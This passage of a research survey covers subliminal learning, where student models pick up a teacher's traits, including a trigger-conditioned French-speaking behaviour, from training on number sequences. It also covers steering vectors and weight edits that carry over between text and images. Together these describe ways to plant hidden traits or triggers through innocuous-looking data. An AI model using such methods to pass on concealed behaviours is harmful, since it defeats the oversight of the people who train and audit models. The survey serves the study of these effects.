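Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the prompt acts like a *steering vector*, a constant vector added to the model's activations. Adding a constant vector has the same effect as changing a bias, which would make the prompted teacher similar to one with slightly different weights. They estimated the vector as the average difference between the teacher's activations with the trait prompt and with a neutral prompt. Fine-tuning on the numbers shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction. Undoing the student's shift along its own learned direction removed more than half of the trait behaviour.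 When they removed the vector from the teacher's activations while the teacher wrote the numbers, students acquired almost none of the trait.

They attribute the dependence on the base model to one vector having several effects. In any model, a cat vector makes words about cats more likely. It also changes the probabilities of numbers, but how it changes them depends on accidental connections in the model's weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) supports this idea with an experiment that added random noise to a model's weights and then started both teacher and student from the resulting model. The noise made subliminal learning substantially stronger.

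A student can acquire more than a single steering vector explains. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to count how often a letter appears in a text, then had it answer unrelated instructions. After a student from the same base model trained on these answers, its counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. With the best single-layer steering vector they found, accuracy was 48.8%. On texts containing the letter more than ten times, which the teacher had not trained on, the student was right 11.1% of the time, while the model with the steering vector was never right.

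A behaviour that depends on a trigger also transferred. The teacher answered in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name, and its students trained only on number sequences. The students answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with the women's names from the teacher's training and 0% of prompts with men's names or no names. To reach this rate, the students had to match the teacher's next-token probabilities. A student trained on sampled numbers instead needed 50 times as much data for a weaker effect.

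The fine-tuning method also affects transfer. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, which restricts each weight update to a low-rank matrix. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, while a student with a rank-1 update did so 87% of the time. Full fine-tuning needed far more data to transfer the preference. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that transfer weakened or disappeared when the system prompt used for testing differed from the one used for fine-tuning.

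### Must teacher and student share a base model?

Dubiński and colleagues found no transfer between model families. They trained a Nemotron model on answers from the Qwen letter-counting teacher, and it counted 9.5% of the test items correctly. A control student trained on answers from the ordinary Qwen model scored 9.3%. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

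In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer between different models. They fine-tuned small language models to prefer an animal, had them write numbers and trained other models on those numbers. They varied whether the teacher's and student's base models shared random initial weights, training data order, size and architecture. The table shows how often a student gave its teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median gain in those cases.

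| Teacher and student | Successful students, per cent | Median gain, points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18 | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14 | 2.5 |

All six conditions produced more successes than chance would explain, so transfer does not require common weights. But transfer between different models was much rarer and weaker, and the medians include only the successful students. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required such long training that the student also became worse at predicting ordinary text.

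Here, "the same initial weights" refers to the weights before pretraining, whereas the theorem requires teacher and student to have the same weights when distillation begins. Two models that start pretraining from the same random weights but are trained on the data in a different order have different weights by then. Their advantage in the table is therefore an empirical finding that the one-step argument does not predict. Among the OLMo models, common initial weights gave no clear advantage when the training corpora differed.

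Number frequencies in the teacher's data may explain some of the transfer between models. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn at random, keeping only how often each number came first in the teacher's replies. This preserved 40 to 92% of the transfer between teachers and students from the same Pythia model, but only 5 to 36% for OLMo. Two models trained on similar text might associate some of the same numbers with the same animals, although this experiment did not test that.

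In a second method, students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, and the preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. However, these probabilities include those of the animals' names, so the training signal is not really unrelated to the trait. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, almost nothing transferred from a small Pythia model to a larger one once the names were removed. Comparing probabilities token by token also requires compatible tokenizers, the components that split text into tokens.

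Feng and colleagues likewise report weak transfer between base models. They also discuss *phantom transfer*, in which training on filtered answers to ordinary questions passes on a liking for the United Kingdom, for example, even between model families. Later work found that such answers still contain subtle traces of the preference, which people and language models can often identify. Another model could learn the preference from those traces in the ordinary way.

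The letter-counting failure is compatible with the weak successes because one study tested a skill in a single pair of families, while the other tested many pairs for small changes in the probability of a word. The theorem gives a sufficient condition for the student to move towards the teacher, so transfer without shared weights does not contradict it. But sharing weights does seem to make the effect much stronger when the data contain only numbers.

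### When a trait learned from numbers affects images

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training a model on numbers also changes how it handles images. The teachers and students were all copies of Qwen3-VL-8B, whose language model processes both text and the output of a vision encoder. A system prompt made each teacher love one of 35 things, such as cats, the colour teal or polka dots. Each student then trained on 100,000 number sequences from its teacher. This training changed only the language model, not the vision encoder.

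The teacher and student thus shared their weights and received the same kind of text, as in ordinary subliminal learning. Only the test involved another modality, so no student learned from a teacher that received different inputs.

To measure the effect, Amjith and colleagues gave the students 160 images unrelated to the trait, such as clouds. Let d be the difference between the base model's average representation of images with the trait and that of comparable images. If h_S and h_0 are the student's and the base model's average representations of the unrelated images, the *image shift* is

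(h_S − h_0) · d / ‖d‖².

A shift of 100% would mean that the unrelated images had moved the whole distance towards images with the trait. The shift was positive for 53 of 56 students. It averaged 5.4% for animals and colours, 9.0% for art styles, 23.8% for patterns and 2.4% for other objects. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without a trait showed almost no shift (−0.1% for animals and colours), so training on numbers was not enough to cause it. With 10,000 sequences, the average shift for animals and colours was only 0.8%. All 18 students based on a second vision-language model, Molmo2, also shifted towards their traits.

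The students' answers about images changed too. When asked which animal or colour an image made them think of, all 30 animal and colour students favoured their own trait more than comparable students did. In pictures that gradually became clearer, 26 of the 30 recognised their trait earlier.

Amjith and colleagues next tested image generation. The image generator Qwen-Image encodes its prompts with the same language model, so they could replace that encoder with a student and leave the rest unchanged. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more of the trait the resulting images contained than images generated with the original encoder.

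| Student's trait | Prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | "My favorite cute creature." | +8.9 |
| Owl | "A creature of the night." | +7.9 |
| Leopard | "A spotted animal." | +9.4 |
| Tiger | "A predator." | +4.2 |
| Colours | Nine prompts, such as "A rose." | +0.6 |
| Art styles | 16 scenes, such as "A garden." | +0.8 |

The animals appeared more often, but the colours and styles hardly changed, even though the colour students' image representations had shifted about as much as the animal students'. The generator receives the language model's representations of the prompt's text but not of images. This experiment therefore tests how a changed text encoder affects an unchanged image generator, which is a different route of transfer from the one in the image-shift test.

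Much of the change was the same for every token. Amjith and colleagues averaged the student's change in activations over text tokens and added the resulting constant vector to every token in the base model. This produced 211% of the student's own image shift. With cat vectors, it also raised the share of cat images by 7.2 points, compared with 5.3 for the students themselves. This can happen without the student learning anything about images, because the same layers process text and image tokens, and a vector acquired from text is added to both.

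The constant vector may also explain why only animals appeared in the generated pictures. When the researchers spread the change caused by naming a colour in the prompt evenly over all the tokens, the generator produced little of the colour, but it did produce the colour when they put the change on the noun alone, such as "dress". An animal could appear even when its change was spread evenly. But this explanation is incomplete, because a colour student's vector had no effect even when they put it on the noun at eight times its normal strength. The vector may be too weak, or it may not point in the direction that the generator uses for colour.

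The students mostly acquired the topic, not the teacher's opinion of it. Owl and crimson students had similar image shifts whether their teachers loved, hated or merely thought about the trait. Students of a cat-hating teacher also generated more cats than the original model did, though fewer than students of a cat-loving teacher. The opinion sometimes transferred in text. Students of crimson-loving teachers named crimson as their favourite in 65% of answers, compared with 3% for students of crimson-hating teachers. There was almost no such difference for cats.

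A trait that does not appear in the pictures can still be detected in the weights. Amjith and colleagues compared each student's weight changes with the directions that represent 12,688 English words in the base model. The trait's name ranked first for 24 of 30 animal and colour students and in the top ten for all 30. The comparison requires the base model but not the training data.

The same fine-tuning would affect CLIP differently, because its text and image encoders share no layers. Fine-tuning the text encoder on numbers would leave every image embedding unchanged. It could change how CLIP classifies images only by moving the embeddings of the class sentences.

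## Directions and edits learned from text that act on images

In Amjith and colleagues' work, student models trained on numbers learned a constant vector that also shifted their representations of images, because text and image tokens pass through the same layers. For the same reason, researchers can deliberately compute a vector from text and add it to image tokens, without paired data or retraining.

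### Computing and adding a steering vector

The usual method starts with pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". If h_i⁺ and h_i⁻ are the model's activations at some layer for the two halves of pair i, the steering vector is the average difference over N pairs:

v = (1/N) Σ_i (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻).

Steering adds αv to the activation h at each chosen token while the model runs. The strength α sets how far the activation moves, and a negative α pushes it towards the opposite concept.

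The subtraction removes whatever the two halves have in common, including the constant offset between text and images. A vector learned from text can therefore work on images even if a happy sentence and a happy picture have very different activations. For this to work, the direction that separates happy from sad sentences must also affect how the model handles pictures.

### Steering between text and image generation

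Zeng, Subramani and colleagues tested this in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (October 2026). They used three models that generate both text and images token by token with the same weights: UniAR (8 billion parameters), Emu3.5 (34 billion) and Liquid (7 billion).

They computed vectors for eight concepts from 100 pairs each. The text pairs were short sentences like those about the chef, and they took the activation at the last word. To make each image pair, they used an image-editing model to alter one picture in two opposite ways. They then averaged the activations over all image tokens. They scaled each vector to length 1 and added it over four consecutive layers (eight in Emu3.5) in the early, middle or late part of the model.

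A language model then compared each steered output with the unsteered one and judged which showed more of the concept. A vector's score is its success rate in these comparisons, averaged over all tested strengths. *Recovery* is the transferred vector's score divided by the score of a vector computed in the output's own modality, so 1 means the two vectors steer equally well. The table shows results for UniAR's middle layers.

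| Concept | Cosine of text and image vectors | Recovery, text vector on images | Recovery, image vector on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sad or happy | 0.47 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Young or old | 0.31 | 1.29 | 0.74 |
| Clean or dirty | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Peaceful or chaotic | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Small or large | −0.02 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Far or near | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Blue or red | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
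| Left or right | −0.02 | 0.07 | not meaningful |

Most vectors transferred well in both directions. Left and right failed, and the text vector for that concept barely steered text either.

Recovery compares vectors that may differ in strength, because Zeng and colleagues tested each kind of vector up to just past the strength at which outputs broke down. For image output, the tested range was 1.5 times as wide for text vectors as for image vectors in UniAR, 3 times as wide in Liquid and 3.3 times as wide in Emu3.5. For text output, the ranges were equal. A text vector may therefore need to be considerably stronger than an image vector to steer images about as well.

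In Emu3.5 and Liquid, text vectors appeared to steer images better than image vectors did, with average recoveries of 1.10 and 1.20. This is mostly because the image vectors were weak, scoring about half as much as in UniAR. A second measure, based on each picture's similarity to versions edited towards either pole, moved by only a few points out of 100 in both models. Image vectors also steered text less reliably in these models, coming close to full recovery only in the late layers.

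The judge was told to ignore quality, so a garbled text that repeats "happy" can count as a success. At the strength where text showed the concept most often, its fluency had fallen to about three quarters of the normal level, while images kept more of their quality.

Wang and Li (2026) had earlier found transfer only from text to images. According to Zeng and colleagues, Wang and Li mainly tested BAGEL, a model with separate weights for generating text and images. That may explain the difference in results, although Wang and Li also computed their vectors differently.

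Some vectors had effects that their examples were not chosen to produce. One computed from pairs such as "I need to go" and "I gotta go" made UniAR draw suits, dress shoes and neatly stacked laundry. A vector meant only to change the tone of a model's writing could therefore also change its pictures if it is active during image generation. In the other direction, a vector for low image resolution made UniAR's writing short and vague. One answer shrank from 65 words to 36 and mentioned a "blurry" view, whereas answers with random vectors of the same size were 57 to 73 words long. A vector for camera height, however, steered images cleanly but hardly affected text.

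### Emotion vectors from stories and faces

Text vectors can affect how a model reads images even if it cannot generate them. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3, three models with about eight billion parameters each that take images as input but only write text.

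Vectors for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise were computed from stories, photographs of faces and synthetic images. Each vector starts as the average activation for one emotion minus the average over all six. The main directions in which neutral examples vary are then removed, and the result is scaled to length 1.

The researchers added a vector half as long as a typical activation at every image token of a new photograph, then measured how much the log-probability of the corresponding emotion word rose. AffectNet and RAF-DB are collections of facial expressions.

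| Model and photographs | Cosine of text and image vectors | Text vector | Image vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, AffectNet | 0.25 | 4.77 | 4.96 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-VL, RAF-DB | 0.24 | 6.07 | 5.34 | 0.25 |
| InternVL3.5, AffectNet | 0.24 | 1.88 | 2.19 | 0.11 |
| InternVL3.5, RAF-DB | 0.23 | 2.40 | 1.88 | 0.07 |
| Ministral-3, AffectNet | 0.20 | 1.20 | 1.29 | 0.02 |
| Ministral-3, RAF-DB | 0.19 | 1.33 | 1.25 | 0.05 |

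The text vectors worked nearly as well as the image vectors on AffectNet and slightly better on RAF-DB, although the two kinds of vector had low cosine similarity to each other. Both kinds also made the other five emotions less likely on average, while random vectors did not.

Steering with Qwen3-VL's image vectors changed the emotion the model named in 47% of photographs but the gender it named in only 2%. On AffectNet, steering raised the steered emotion's log-probability by 2.37 when the question was about the person shown and by 1.61 when it was about the assistant. Part of the effect therefore seems to be a general bias towards the emotion rather than a change in how the model interprets the face.

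A large average rise also doesn't always change the answer. Across 3,500 photographs, the disgust vector changed the answer to disgust less than 1% of the time, while the other five vectors changed it to their own targets in 14 to 60% of cases.

### Why a low cosine does not rule out transfer

As with mismatched embeddings under a linear head, only the part of a steering vector v that lies along the weights w affects the score w·h: adding αv changes it by α(w·v). Take w = (1, 0, 0) and two vectors of length 1:

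- text vector: (0.5, 0.87, 0)
- image vector: (0.5, 0, 0.87)

The two vectors have a cosine of only 0.25, but both raise the score by 0.5α. Each also has a large component that the other lacks and that doesn't affect the answer. These components may reflect the style of the stories or the lighting of the photographs. The same formula can explain why some transferred vectors must be applied at greater strength. If the text vector had a component of only 0.3 along w and the image vector had 0.9, the text vector would need three times the strength to raise the score by the same amount.

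Another experiment by Xing and colleagues supports this explanation. They aligned and averaged the vectors from all three models and all sources to get a shared subspace, then split each of Qwen3-VL's vectors into the part inside that subspace and the remainder. The shared part steered slightly better than the full vector, even though the cosine between the two averaged only about 0.6. The remainder had very little effect.

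The UniAR results show that the cosine between a concept's text and image vectors can be a poor guide to how well they transfer. The vectors for "far or near" had a cosine of only 0.03 but transferred well from text to images and from images to text. Those for "blue or red" had the highest cosine, 0.60, but the image vector recovered less than half of the text vector's effect on text. Across concepts and layers, the rank correlation between cosine and recovery was 0.76 for UniAR's text vectors applied to images, but −0.27 for Emu3.5's.

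A cosine of 0.25 is still far above chance, because two random vectors in UniAR's 4,096 dimensions rarely have a cosine more than about 0.03 from zero. Cosine similarity can show that two vectors have something in common, but not whether the model uses it.

How well a rotation maps text emotion vectors onto image emotion vectors does not reliably show whether the text vectors will steer a model on images. Xing and colleagues fitted a rotation on five emotions and tested it on the sixth. The cosine between the rotated text vector and the image vector was 0.29 to 0.53 for AffectNet and the synthetic images. It was only 0.08 to 0.21 for RAF-DB, yet text vectors steered RAF-DB photographs at least as well as image vectors did. Testing a rotation on the same emotions used to fit it is even less informative, because the cosine then reached 0.86 even with random vectors in place of the image vectors.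 A direct test of transfer is to add the text vector while the model processes an image, measure the output, and compare it with the output after adding a random vector of equal length.

### Moving an emotion vector to another model

Ministral-3's emotion vectors had cosine similarities of almost exactly zero with Qwen3-VL's, and adding them to Qwen3-VL had no effect. Xing and colleagues therefore fitted an orthogonal map between the two models' activations for the same 3,000 images, without using any emotion vectors or labels. The table shows the effect of Ministral-3's vectors on Qwen3-VL's reading of AffectNet photographs, measured as before.

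| Map | Image vectors: cosine | Image vectors: effect | Text vectors: cosine | Text vectors: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Fitted on neutral faces | 0.70 | 4.11 | 0.21 | 2.83 |
| Fitted on ImageNet | 0.47 | 3.33 | 0.29 | 3.01 |

Qwen3-VL's own image vectors had an effect of 4.96. A vector computed from one model's processing of stories can thus change how another model interprets faces, through a map fitted only on ordinary photographs. This worked much more clearly than Cárdenas Piepereit's attempts to move whole internal states between language models, but the task was also easier because the vector only had to favour one of a few emotion words and acted at every image token.

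The map is unnecessary when the models already have similar coordinates. InternVL3.5's language model is based on Qwen3. Its text vectors had a cosine of 0.93 with Qwen3-VL's and steered that model well without a map (effect 4.45). The ImageNet map lowered the cosine to 0.35 and the effect to 3.21, probably because a map fitted on image activations is less accurate for text directions. For image vectors, the face map raised the cosine from 0.71 to 0.83 but lowered the effect from 4.83 to 4.46.

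### Reasoning vectors from written problems

A vector can also represent a way of reasoning instead of a concept. *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) notes that a language model sometimes reasons worse after developers train it to accept images. The paper's method takes a vector from the original language model and adds it to the vision-language model built from that model.

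To compute the vector, the original model processes each question and its answer twice, once with a worked solution in between and once without. The vector is the average difference between the two runs in the activations of the answer's tokens. For the mathematics tests with pictures, the vector was computed from problems in GSM8K, which contains only text.

The table gives average accuracy over six benchmarks, in per cent.

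| Vector added | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6 | 67.8 |
| Random, same length | 66.4 | 66.1 |
| From the vision-language model itself | 67.5 | 68.3 |
| From the original language model | 68.3 | 69.0 |

The results with random vectors show that a disturbance of the same size is not enough. However, the comparison slightly favours the reasoning vectors, because the researchers chose the layer where the reasoning vectors worked best on 100 examples and used the same layer for the random ones.

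Three of the six benchmarks contain no images. For Qwen2.5-VL, the average gain was 2.5 points on those three and 0.8 on the three with images. For InternVL2.5, it was 1.1 points without images and 1.3 with them. The largest gain on a test with images, 2.3 points on MathVision, amounts to seven of 304 questions.

The procedure adds the vector only to language tokens, so it may improve the model's reasoning after it has read the picture, but it can't correct a misread diagram. It also depends on the vision-language model having started from the weights of the model that supplied the vector.

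### Neurons shared by language and vision-language models

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, looked in the weights for a mechanism common to language models and vision-language models. They defined a neuron as one row or column of a weight matrix and called it active if setting it to zero changed the model's output by more than a threshold on every test problem. The language model solved written mathematics problems, and the vision-language model solved geometry problems with diagrams.

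Of the 6,312 neurons active in Qwen2.5-Math-7B or Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 4,703 (74.5%) were active in both. A large overlap is expected because both models descend from Qwen2.5, but there was also some overlap between models with different language backbones.

Setting the shared neurons to zero reduced three vision-language models' accuracy to zero on MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures. Removing the same number of random neurons reduced it less. Cui and colleagues conclude that the shared neurons are specific to reasoning, but this experiment doesn't establish that. They selected neurons whose removal always changes the output, so removing thousands of them might stop a model from answering anything coherently. A better control would remove neurons that are equally important for tasks that don't require reasoning.

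They also used the shared neurons to copy ability from text models into vision-language models. The new weights are

W_new = W_vision + β · M(Δ),

where Δ is a low-rank approximation of the text model's weights minus the vision-language model's. M keeps only the entries for shared neurons, and β sets the strength. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this raised one MathVista score from 48.8 to 53.3 and another from 37.5 to 42.1. Gains on these scores were below one point for the three models outside the Qwen2.5-VL family, and one score fell slightly.

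Scores on general perception tests stayed about the same. Some of the largest gains may have little to do with reasoning. For example, one model rose from exactly zero to 18.6% on the exam benchmark MMMU-Pro, which suggests that the grader could not parse its original answers.

### Whether training on text governs behaviour on images

Training a model on text does not guarantee the same change in how it handles images, even when the same weights process both. Zeng and colleagues cite a benchmark by Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, in which edits made to facts through text mostly did not carry over to generated images. A July 2026 study of *unlearning*, which trains a model to lose chosen knowledge, found that in three architectures the effect transferred only partly between modalities, and more in one direction than the other.

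Such failures are compatible with successful steering, because a change to the weights takes effect only for certain activations. The simplest weight edit adds a matrix u kᵀ to a layer. For an activation x, this changes the layer's output by

u (k·x).

Suppose training on text produced k = (1, 0). The edit would then change the output by 2u for a text activation of (2, 1) and by 3u for an image activation of (3, 1). But if image activations mostly lie elsewhere, for example at (0.1, 3), the change is only 0.1u. Steering, by contrast, adds the same vector whatever the activation is.

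In UniAR, image and text activations lie far apart. The average activation for happy pictures was 53 times farther from the average for happy sentences than from the average for sad pictures. This distance could be one reason edits fail to carry over, although neither steering study tested it.

Safety training faces the same difficulty, because a model that has learned to refuse certain written requests must also recognise them in a picture. Zeng and colleagues suggest that an intervention that makes a model safer in text should carry over to images, but their eight concepts did not include refusal or harmful content. If adding a refusal vector at image tokens made a model refuse, that would show only that the direction can cause refusal there. Finding out whether a harmful picture activates the direction on its own would require tests with images.
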